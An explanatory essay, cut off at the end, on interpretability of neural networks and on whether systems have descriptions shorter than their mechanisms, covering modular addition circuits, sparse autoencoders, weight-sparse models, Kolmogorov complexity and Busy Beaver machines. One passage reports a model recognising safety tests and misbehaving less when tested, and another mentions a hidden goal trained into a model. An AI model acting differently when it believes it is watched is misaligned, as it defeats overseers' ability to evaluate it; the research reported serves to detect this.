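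This is a good reason to expect structure inside a network, but a weaker reason to expect structure that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file compresses its contents but doesn't help anyone understand them. They call the missing premise the principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its weak form, it holds that people can understand most of what is important for such a system's behaviour. It would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts" that nobody could grasp even with good explanations and plenty of time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture and don't argue that it is true.

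They also think that the right amount of detail depends on what the explanation is for. A rough account may be enough to steer a model, but guaranteeing that the model is safe requires a much more precise one.

### A network that adds on a circle

Researchers have found complete algorithms inside a few small networks. The best-known example is a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, that adds numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. For example, 100 plus 50 is 150, which is one full turn plus 37, so the answer is 37.

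Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly. The network has about 227,000 weights. Its attention layer combines information about the two numbers and is followed by 512 neurons. The researchers did not program in a method of addition, so they had to work out the network's method from its weights and the activity of its neurons.

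The network first places each number on five circles, one for each of the frequencies *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On each circle, it places the number *a* at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113, and represents it by the coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*).

The attention layer and the neurons then combine the coordinates of *a* and *b* to find the point for their sum:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

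sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Adding whole turns doesn't change where a point sits on a circle, so 150 and 37 end up in the same place. The network therefore doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113.

Finally, the network gives every possible answer *c* a score, using another identity:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

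The score for each frequency equals 1 for the right answer and less for every other. With a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998. The network widens this gap by adding the scores for all five frequencies. If the frequencies had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account and found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies played a noticeable part in how the network represents the numbers, and that the network made significant use of only five of those later on. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with one frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activity. When they replaced those neurons with their formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy stayed the same.

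They also removed parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. When they blocked the ten directions in which the neurons pass on the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

"It adds modulo 113" describes the network's behaviour more briefly than this account does. Even the full table of answers would fit into 11 kilobytes, while the weights take up about 900. But neither that description nor the table shows that the network uses circles.

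With this account, the researchers could also detect progress in training that didn't show in the network's answers. The network soon memorised its training pairs, but it got most new pairs wrong for thousands of rounds of training and then improved suddenly, a phenomenon known as *grokking*. By measuring how much the output depended on the five frequencies, the researchers found that the circular method had started to develop after about 1,400 rounds, although the sudden improvement came only after about 9,400. They could not predict when that improvement would happen.

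Later research has extended and complicated this result. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis to other mathematical operations. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that changing the training settings can produce a different circuit for the same task, and proposes a more abstract algorithm that these circuits share.

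A mechanism can seem complicated because researchers are describing it in the wrong terms. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed messier than those that add, because they appeared to use every frequency. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was only because researchers had analysed them with a tool suited to addition. Every number from 1 to 6, for example, is a power of 3 modulo 7. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. A network can therefore multiply by adding exponents, and when researchers order the numbers by exponent, they find that the network uses only a few frequencies.

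### Neurons with several meanings

A language model performs many operations, and its individual neurons are hard to interpret. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Image networks have such neurons too. One in InceptionV1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

The most popular explanation has been *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, but 512 neurons form 130,816. This only works if the concepts rarely occur together, because a text about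 a cat on a chair would activate all three neurons, and so would a text about a cat eating bread.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to separate the concepts again. It converts the activity of the neurons, a list of numbers *x*, into a much longer list of features *f*, and then uses the features to reconstruct the original activity as closely as possible. If *x̂* is the reconstruction, a common version of the training objective is to minimise

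|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ Σ |*fᵢ*|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the total activity of the features, weighted by λ. The autoencoder therefore learns to use only a few features at a time. In the example, it should ideally learn one feature for cats, one for chairs and one for bread. Researchers then try to name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

Sparse autoencoders caused great excitement in 2023, when researchers used them on an artificially simple model with 512 neurons and found, among other features, one that seemed to represent God. The Astral Codex Ten post describes the disappointment that followed. On closer inspection, such a feature might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection to God. Different teams produced different lists of features for the same model. Sparse autoencoders also leave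 some of the neurons' activity unexplained. They can find seemingly meaningful features even in networks with random weights, so a convincing list of features doesn't prove that the network has learned them.

### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent the mixing instead of undoing it. They trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which made it hard for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

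The researchers chose 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each task while every other part of the model stayed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One early neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second signal from there to the end of the text, where that signal determines the closing mark. The circuit has only nine connections. The model could still do the tasks when the researchers froze everything outside such circuits, but it did much worse when they removed only the circuits.

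Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list should dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists did cause this mistake, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

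These examples come from three circuits that the researchers chose to interpret by hand because they looked simple, spending about a day on each. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so the team doesn't expect anyone to build leading models this way. But it also trained some sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with extra layers that translate between the two. In one case, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to use the wrong mark.

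A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models. Gao's team nevertheless allowed that more capable models might do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

### Chirimuuta's objection

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2022), in *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*, doubts that scientists should expect to find levels in systems nobody designed. She notes that Marr explained all three of his levels with machines before he mentioned the brain. Daniel Dennett had observed that the levels match an engineer's steps of deciding what a device should do, planning how it will do it, and then building it. A cash register has separate levels because its designers worked in this order.

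Evolution often gives an old trait a new use, so one part of an organism can end up with several functions. Some biologists who study signalling inside cells describe everything as affecting everything else, which is the opposite of Herbert Simon's nearly decomposable system. Engineers separate the components of a computer that process information from those that merely keep it running, but in a brain the same chemistry may do both. A neuroscientist who ignores that chemistry could miss part of how the brain thinks.

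Chirimuuta adds that comparing brains with machines helped because people understood the machines, and that this advantage disappears with deep neural networks, which organise themselves. She cites an account of the Hixon Symposium in which von Neumann predicted that the builders of automata would become as helpless before their creations as people are before complex natural phenomena.

The best reply is that researchers can test whether a system has levels rather than assume it does. Nobody designed the method that the modular addition network uses, yet an algorithm describes it at a level between its specification and its weights, and the researchers confirmed this by replacing and removing parts. Such tests are much easier on a network than on a brain, since a network has no metabolism and researchers can change any number in it exactly. Dennett recommended first assuming that an evolved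 system is well designed, then looking for ways in which it isn't. Chirimuuta worries that this first assumption may usually be too far off to help.

A description in simpler parts was close enough for modular addition and quotation marks. But both tasks have a simple solution that people already knew or could easily recognise, so these successes are only weak evidence that one could describe how a model writes an essay in the same way. Another possible reply is that developers can use weight-sparse training to impose simpler parts on a network that would not otherwise have them. Anyone who gives this reply accepts much of Chirimuuta's argument, because the simplicity then comes partly from the designers.

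### The turn to practical aims

Neel Nanda, who did most of the work on modular addition, now leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that his team had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It would instead work on specific safety problems, starting with the simplest methods and measuring success on practical tasks.

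The team gave several reasons why complete reverse-engineering still seemed far off. One is self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate when researchers disable one part. The removal tests that worked so well on the modular addition network can then give misleading results. Models also increasingly work through long chains of reasoning and use external tools, which makes their algorithms much more complicated. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and came to regret measuring progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activity. The autoencoders had performed disappointingly in practical tests, but they remained useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model.

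Its main example of the new approach came from Anthropic. On Anthropic's existing safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with this recognition. When they subtracted this direction, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders worked no better than this simple method. The researchers understood very little about how the model recognised tests, but they had to look inside it to correct a misleading behavioural result.

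*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and doesn't call for researchers to stop pursuing it. One critic still replied to the post on the Alignment Forum that this kind of planning discourages major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. Others answered that most progress comes from modest steps.

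Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse models, defended the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compared testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can let a programmer hold wrong assumptions for a long time. He also argued that people who don't know why a safety method works won't know when it will stop working, and that future models may be very different from today's. As evidence of progress, he noted that in a 2022 study, explaining one simple behaviour took more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, while his team could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models it had trained for the purpose. He admitted that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation.

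A commenter on Gao's post replied that no person can hold every detail of a large model in mind. Answering even one question about it with certainty would also require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. Wentworth said one must rule out such a hidden connection before dividing a gearbox in two, but a model with billions of weights has far more places where one could be.

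In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the AI start-up Goodfire, who had helped to develop the idea of superposition, argued that most neurons have a single meaning that researchers had failed to recognise. This challenged the assumption that had led researchers to sparse autoencoders. In his view, the neuron for cats and cars detects a pointed shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face. Other neurons start with one meaning and acquire others. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, quotes the example of a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

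In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model from OpenAI. With modern AI tools, he later found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. His preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, a newer model, was about 90%. Mowshowitz considered this work important but warned against reading it as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because the figures aren't comparable.

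If Cammarata is right, neurons may be the simpler parts researchers were looking for. Nanda objects, according to Hindustan Times, that knowing some of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

A name for a neuron, such as "pointed shapes", is also a much weaker explanation than the formulas in the modular addition network. Gao had proposed a stricter test, in which researchers replace a part's real activity with the activity their explanation predicts and measure how much worse the model performs. Nanda's team did this for 433 neurons using exact formulas. "Pointed shapes" isn't a formula, so before running the test, a person or another AI model would first have to estimate how strongly the neuron should respond to each picture.

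## Is there a description shorter than the system itself?

The views described so far differ on whether a complicated system has a complete description much shorter than a list of its parts. A system picked at random almost never has one. For systems that people build or train, the answer depends mainly on how much time the reader of the description has.

### Shannon's counting argument

The proof for random systems goes back to Claude Shannon's paper *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949). Shannon compared the number of possible behaviours with the number of small circuits. He was writing about relays, but the argument also works for logic gates.

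A circuit with *n* input bits and one output bit has a table of behaviour with 2^*n* rows. Each row can end in 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2^*n*) possible tables. Two inputs allow 2^4 = 16 tables, one for each rule a two-input gate can follow. Twenty inputs allow 2^1,048,576 tables.

Suppose a circuit with 20 inputs has 30,000 gates. Its wiring list uses 4 bits for each gate's rule and about 15 bits for each of the gate's two sources, which comes to just under 34 bits per gate and about 1,012,000 bits in total. There are therefore at most 2^1,012,000 such lists, so at most one table in 2^36,000 can be computed by a circuit this small.

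The first count included each circuit an enormous number of times, because renumbering the gates changes the list but not the circuit. Counting each circuit only once gives a higher figure: almost every function of 20 bits needs at least 52,000 gates. This fits the general result that almost all functions of *n* bits need about 2^*n*/*n* gates, which is 52,429 when *n* is 20. *Separating Circuits* (2021) also gives Oleg Lupanov's 1958 result that for large *n* no function needs many more gates than this.

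The 64-bit adder is a rare exception. It has 128 inputs, and a typical function of 128 bits needs about 3 × 10^36 gates to produce a single output bit. The adder produces 65 output bits with 317 gates.

The most compact list of 52,000 gates is about as long as the table of behaviour. *On the Incompressibility of Truth With Application to Circuit Complexity* (2025) interprets Shannon's result as showing that such a circuit hardly compresses the table. For a typical function, then, the mechanism and the table are about equally long, and no shorter description exists.

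Almost every function needs a large circuit even if the circuit is allowed some mistakes. *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* (2025) points out that Shannon's argument also covers circuits that only approximate a function. By a similar count, for almost every function of 20 inputs, a circuit needs about 29,000 gates to be right on 90% of input combinations and about 1,900 to be right on just 60%.

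However, almost all of these functions are patternless tables that nobody would want to build. It is much harder to prove that a particular, useful function needs a large circuit. *A Variant of the VC-dimension with Applications to Depth-3 Circuits* (2021) reports that the best such bound for any explicitly defined function was barely above 3*n* gates, or little more than 60 gates for 20 inputs. A paper that an OpenAI model produced in November 2026 may contain the first bound that grows faster than the input's length, for the problem of checking whether a list contains duplicates. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, the company didn't announce this bound. Two computer scientists noticed it in a long proof about multiplying matrices, and specialists still have to verify it.

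### Kolmogorov complexity

A circuit is only one way to describe a function. In the 1960s the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov and others found a more general measure. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* and then stops. The choice of programming language makes little difference, because adding a translator of fixed length lets a program written in one language run in another.

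The adder's table has about 2 × 10^40 bits, but its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny because a program of a few lines could go through all pairs of numbers and print their sums. The program would never finish in practice, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on running time.

By this measure, a mechanism counts as a description of its behaviour. We can take any circuit's wiring list and add a simulator, a program that feeds every possible input into the listed circuit and prints the outputs. The result is a program that prints the whole table, so

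*K*(behaviour) ≤ *K*(mechanism) + *c*

where *c* is the length of the simulator, perhaps a kilobyte. If the wiring list of the visual brain takes up 8 terabytes, a complete description of what that network does needs at most 8 terabytes and a kilobyte. Von Neumann's claim in Illinois, that a highly complicated object is simpler than a description of its functions, is therefore false by this measure.

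The description of a mechanism can be much longer than the description of its behaviour, since a machine might have a billion gates that aren't connected to the output. But the smallest circuit for a given table can be described as "the first one, in order of size, that produces this table", and a program could find it by testing circuits one after another. Its description is therefore at most slightly longer than the description of the behaviour. So a function and its smallest circuit have descriptions of about the same length at every level of complexity, and there is no threshold above which one becomes shorter.

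In 1948 von Neumann suggested, more cautiously, that a real object might be its own simplest description. This could still be true of an object whose wiring list is incompressible, but a theorem Gregory Chaitin published in 1974 shows that nobody can prove it of a particular large object.

Suppose a program of a few thousand bits searches through all proofs until it finds one showing that some string has a complexity of more than a billion bits, then prints that string. If it found such a proof, the proof would be wrong, because the program would have printed the string using far fewer than a billion bits. A sound proof system therefore contains no such proof for any string, although nearly all long strings are that complex. As Finzi, Qiu and colleagues note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), the limit on provable complexity is often no more than a few thousand bits.

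The suggestion about the visual brain is therefore one that researchers could refute, by finding a short description, but never prove.

### Perfect chess

The hardest cases for von Neumann's conjecture are systems with a short specification and an enormous mechanism. "Always choose a move that secures the best result you can force" specifies perfect chess, and the rules add only a few pages. A machine that played by looking up each position in a table would need more than 10^40 entries.

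People have already built a small part of this table. It covers the more than 400 trillion positions with up to seven pieces and takes up about 18 terabytes. If the table counts as the machine's structure, the machine is very complicated but its function is much shorter to describe than its structure, which is the opposite of what von Neumann conjectured.

But as in Go, a small machine can also play chess perfectly by exhaustive search, because it needs to store only the sequence of moves it is examining. The rules limit a game to several thousand moves, so a modest memory is enough. In 1950 Shannon estimated that about 10^120 chess games are possible. At a billion games a second, the machine would take about 10^103 years to choose its first move.

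| Description of perfect play | Length | Time to find a move |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and exhaustive search | A few kilobytes | About 10^103 years |
| Table of all positions | More than 10^40 entries | One look-up |
| Shortest program that answers within a minute | Unknown | Up to a minute |

Whether chess is a counterexample therefore depends on whether a description must let its reader compute the output in a reasonable time. Without that requirement, the function has a short description, but so does a mechanism that performs it. With it, the specification is inadequate, and nobody knows how long an adequate description would be. Gödel's stricter standard for a complete description doesn't settle this, because it requires a mechanical procedure but sets no time limit.

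Nobody has proved that a machine has to be large to play perfect chess quickly. Such a proof now exists for another function with a short definition, the *permanent* of a square grid of numbers. The permanent is the sum of all the products we can make by multiplying one number from each row and one from each column, using each row and column exactly once. For a grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, it is *ad* + *bc*. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that a 13 by 13 grid has more than six billion products.

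The *determinant* uses the same products but subtracts half of them, so for the small grid it is *ad* − *bc*. A well-known shortcut calculates it in about a thousand steps for the larger grid. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. On 23 November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published independent proofs of his conjecture, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Any family of circuits that calculates the permanent by addition and multiplication needs a number of operations that grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

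A function that takes one sentence to define can require a mechanism with a huge number of parts. This is a counterexample if we measure a structure by counting its parts or listing its wires, but not if we use Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program could generate the wiring for a grid of any size.

### Descriptions with a time limit

Finzi and colleagues tried to include computing time in the measure. They were puzzled by AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Its recipe is short too, so by Kolmogorov's measure the megabytes of trained weights contain almost no information. Yet the weights are clearly worth having, because producing them took thousands of hours on specialised processors.

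Their solution is to consider only programs that run within a time limit *T*. Each program *P* gives a probability to every possible set of data *X*. The best program is the one that minimises

|*P*| + the average of log₂(1/*P*(*X*))

where |*P*| is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the number of bits needed to record the data with the help of its predictions. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the best program the *epiplexity* of the data. It measures how much structure an observer with that much time can use. Anything in the second term looks random to that observer.

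Researchers tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are either black or white. A cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours, so a table with eight rows, called a rule, describes the whole mechanism. The researchers trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. With rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress because they could not distinguish the result from randomness. With rule 54, they kept improving and learned much more structure than with either of the other rules. Each of these rules can be written in 8 bits, so the length of a mechanism is a poor guide to the length of a description that an observer can use.

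A usable description can even be longer than the mechanism. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever gave the example of a detective story. The writer can choose the murderer and then invent the clues, but a reader has to work out who it is from the clues. Finzi and colleagues created a similar problem by hiding some of the starting cells of rule 30 from a model and asking it to predict the cells after four steps. The computation needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if the model had to learn to test every possible combination, a procedure that was not in the program that generated the data.

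This is the best support for von Neumann's conjecture so far. An observer with less time or information than the machine may need a longer description for what the machine does than for the machine itself. But the effect occurs with an 8-bit rule, so it doesn't require a complicated mechanism. It also disappears for an observer who can see the whole input and has enough time to run the mechanism.

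### Legg's theorem

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) proved that no short program can learn to predict everything, which seems to show that any powerful learned system must be complicated. He counted a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes, and measured the complexity of an infinite sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it.

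A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* bits must itself have a complexity of at least *n* bits, minus a constant. Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than *n* bits is enough, so the bound is nearly exact.

The theorem applies only to predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to that level. A predictor can learn some sequences far more complex than itself. One that always predicts 0 can learn any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, however complicated its beginning. Legg also described a short predictor that learns every sequence whose first *n* bits some program can generate in fewer than 2^*n* steps, for all large enough *n*. That covers any sequence a real computer could produce for long, so the sequences that require a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute.

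The short predictor is as impractical as exhaustive search in chess. After reading *n* bits, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps and predicts using the first one whose output matches what it has read. After 100 bits, it has to run about 10^30 programs for about 10^30 steps each.

Legg noted that his theorem also holds for measures of complexity that include computing time. Under such a measure, a predictor that can learn everything up to a given level of complexity must be about that complex itself. But English text is only a tiny part of what such a predictor would have to learn.

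### Was inscrutable AI inevitable?

Legg's theorem came up in the forum debate that Byrnes started in August 2025. In response to a 2022 tweet by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, he asked what the alternative to an inscrutable AI could have been, given how many facts about tyres and everything else a capable system has to contain.

One commenter cited the theorem to argue that fully understanding a learned system had never been possible, and that AI would become harder to interpret as it improved. The theorem does not establish this, because a good predictor might be readable even if it must be long. A telephone directory, for example, is almost incompressible because nobody can derive one person's number from another's, but anyone who knows the alphabet can use it.

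Another commenter suggested that a learning algorithm could have stored its knowledge in a similarly orderly way. It might have produced a billion concepts, each with a known format and role, so that people could look up what the system believed about tyres. Someone else thought only an AI's values had to be readable, and its knowledge of the world could remain opaque.

The main objection to these proposals was historical. Since the 1980s, projects such as Cyc have tried to give computers knowledge as readable definitions and rules, but systems that learn large arrays of numbers have beaten them on nearly every test. This record does not show that readable systems must always be less successful.

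Programmers who need to prove that a program is safe usually restrict how they write it, because proving anything about an arbitrary finished program is very difficult. Weight-sparse training restricts a learned system in a similar way, but takes much more computation. Byrnes's argument makes it likely that a capable AI has to contain a great deal of information. Whether it also has to be inscrutable is still open, and may depend on how much extra computation developers are willing to use to avoid that.

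### How small trained networks can become

Trained networks are usually larger than they need to be. Engineers shrink them by *pruning*, which removes weights that have little effect, and by *distillation*, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. In 2016, a network called SqueezeNet recognised objects in photographs as accurately as AlexNet, a 2012 network with 60 million weights, using a fiftieth as many weights. In 2023, a pruning method called SparseGPT removed more than half of the 175 billion weights in a language model with little loss of accuracy.

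According to Lillicrap and Kording, researchers in 2019 could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Later methods may have lowered this figure. Lillicrap and Kording also stressed that the compressed networks were no easier for people to understand. Pruning and distillation are designed to preserve a network's outputs, and neither method rewards a structure that people can follow.

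The number of weights also exaggerates how much a network has learned. Finzi and colleagues estimate the information in a network from its training. They consider a sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits the training text one token at a time, using the network's predictions to shorten the message, and both networks then train on that token. At the end, the receiver has the text and a copy of the trained network. The length of the whole message, minus the bits that the trained network would have needed for the same text, is an estimate of the information in the network. On a graph of the loss during training, this is the area between the curve and its final level.

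The corrected scaling formula gives a rough figure for Chinchilla, the language model with 70 billion weights. The part of the loss that depends on the amount of data ends at 0.075 after 1.4 trillion tokens. If the loss fell during training as the formula describes, the area is

*β*/(1 − *β*) × 0.075 × 1.4 × 10^12 ≈ 6.1 × 10^10

with *β* = 0.3658. Dividing by 0.693 converts this to about 8.8 × 10^10 bits, or 11 gigabytes. The weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the network has a description about 13 times shorter than the list of its weights. This may still be too long, because Finzi and colleagues' more rigorous method usually gives lower estimates.

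This description is smaller than the weights, but eleven gigabytes is still as much as about 11,000 long books. Like the weights, it can't be understood by reading it, because it consists of corrections to a network's predictions. The only way to use it is to repeat the training.

### What sparse autoencoders lose

Sparse autoencoders re-describe a network's activity as features that people can hope to name, and this usually makes the description longer. For example, one layer of the smallest GPT-2 model outputs 768 numbers for each token. An autoencoder that turns these into 32,768 features and back again needs about 50 million weights, while the whole model has 124 million. Autoencoders of this size for all 12 layers would together need about five times as many weights as the model.

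Researchers can measure what this description leaves out by replacing the network's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and running the rest of the network. In 2024 OpenAI did this with GPT-4 and an autoencoder with 16 million features. The loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's computation.

Whether this error is large depends on what it is compared with. If Chinchilla had been trained with a tenth of the computation, with its weights and training data reduced by the same factor, its loss would have been about 2.05 instead of 1.97. That is only 4% higher, and the typical probability of the correct next token would have fallen from about 14% to 13%. But most of the loss would remain after any amount of training, and the part that training can remove would have been about 50% larger.

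These 16 million features are therefore a long but partial description of GPT-4's activity. Describing each feature in ten words would take 160 million words and would still not explain how the network computes the features or uses them later.

### Wolfram's minimal models

A small network can be as hard to understand as a large one. Stephen Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* demonstrates this by replacing neural networks with much simpler systems that still learn. One is a grid in which each cell follows one of two rules, such as AND and XOR (which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1). To train the grid, a program changes the rule of one randomly chosen cell at a time and keeps each change unless it makes the result worse.

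In one task, the grid had to produce a pattern that survived for exactly 30 steps. The program found a solution after trying 1,705 changes, 780 of which contributed to the final grid. Different runs found different solutions, and most looked random. In a similar task with a target of 50 steps, Wolfram could build a simple solution by putting one cell with the second rule in the right place, but random changes normally didn't find it.

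He also searched for the smallest grids that compute particular functions. One was rule 30, for which a readable formula exists:

*a* XOR *b* XOR *c* XOR (*b* AND *c*)

A grid built from this formula is easy to follow because each part corresponds to a part of the formula. The smallest grids for the same function are much smaller but have no obvious structure. Grids found by random changes were also smaller than the constructed one and similarly hard to read. The two circuits for adding five bits show a milder difference, with the less obvious design saving only one gate. A designer who wants people to understand a circuit may have to make it larger than necessary.

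Wolfram concludes that training picks out complicated processes that happen to give the right results, and that we shouldn't expect a general explanation of how they do it. His reason is computational irreducibility, the idea that for many processes there is no quicker way to find the outcome than to run them. He makes an exception for "pockets" of regularity, such as the smooth loss curves of large models.

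Wolfram's experiments are good evidence that small size doesn't make a system understandable, but weaker evidence that trained networks have no understandable mechanism. He judged most of the grids by looking at them, and the modular addition network also looked disorderly until researchers analysed it in terms of circles and frequencies. The training method also matters. When Wolfram started from a uniform grid and always made the change that helped most, instead of trying changes at random, the program found an orderly, mechanical solution to the survival task. The same method usually got stuck on the harder task of learning a numerical function.

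## Does knowing the mechanism allow prediction of the behaviour?

Anyone who has the rules of one of Wolfram's grids can run it and see what it does, even though most of the grids are too tangled to follow by eye. Similarly, if we fully know the mechanism of a deterministic system, we can predict its output for a given input by simulating it. Each simulation takes about as much work as the system itself does and covers only one input. Knowing the mechanism is more useful if it gives a quicker answer, or an answer about many inputs at once.

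### The Busy Beaver

The Busy Beaver function comes from a game that the mathematician Tibor Radó invented in 1962. All Turing machines with *n* states and two symbols start on a tape of zeros, and the one that runs longest before halting wins. This is the winner for five states:

| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
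| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, go to B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, go to D |
| E | halt | write 0, move left, go to A |

These ten entries, which fit into 50 bits, are the whole mechanism. The machine halts after 47,176,870 steps, but reading the table gives no hint of that number, or even that the machine halts.

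A computer can run the machine in about a second, but *Problems in number theory from busy beaver competition* (Michel, 2013) also reduces the run to three arithmetic rules. Suppose the tape contains a single block of *n* ones, and the machine is in state A on the blank square just to the left of it. If *n* = 3*k*, the machine eventually returns to the same arrangement with a block of 5*k* + 6 ones. If *n* = 3*k* + 1, the new block has 5*k* + 9 ones. If *n* = 3*k* + 2, the machine halts.

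Starting from a blank tape, the block lengths are 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284. The last number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the machine halts. Fifteen applications of the rules replace 47 million steps, but we still have to apply them one after another to find out when the machine halts. If the remainders were random, the machine would have had only about a 1 in 290 chance of continuing past the first fourteen applications. This is less surprising given that the machine holds the record among many millions. Michel pointed out that whether such a machine halts from every starting arrangement is an open problem in number theory.

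Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the record-holding five-state Turing machine in 1989. Proving that it holds the record also required determining whether each of its competitors halts. An online group whose members mostly had no academic post did this, and a contributor known as mxdys released the finished proof in spring 2024. The proof is written for Coq, a program that checks every logical step. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains how the proof deals with 181,385,789 machines. It relies mainly on *deciders*, programs that each recognise certain families of machines that halt or run forever. No decider can work for every Turing machine, because the halting problem is unsolvable, but together the deciders settled all but 13 of the five-state machines. People proved individually that those 13 never halt. One of them begins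 to repeat itself only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps, so nobody could have discovered the repetition by running the machine step by step.

### Six-state machines that nobody can settle

Some six-state Turing machines have a simple, exact description but are still hard to predict. One of them, Antihydra, in effect starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 1.5, rounding down to a whole number each time. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202. Antihydra halts if, at any point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

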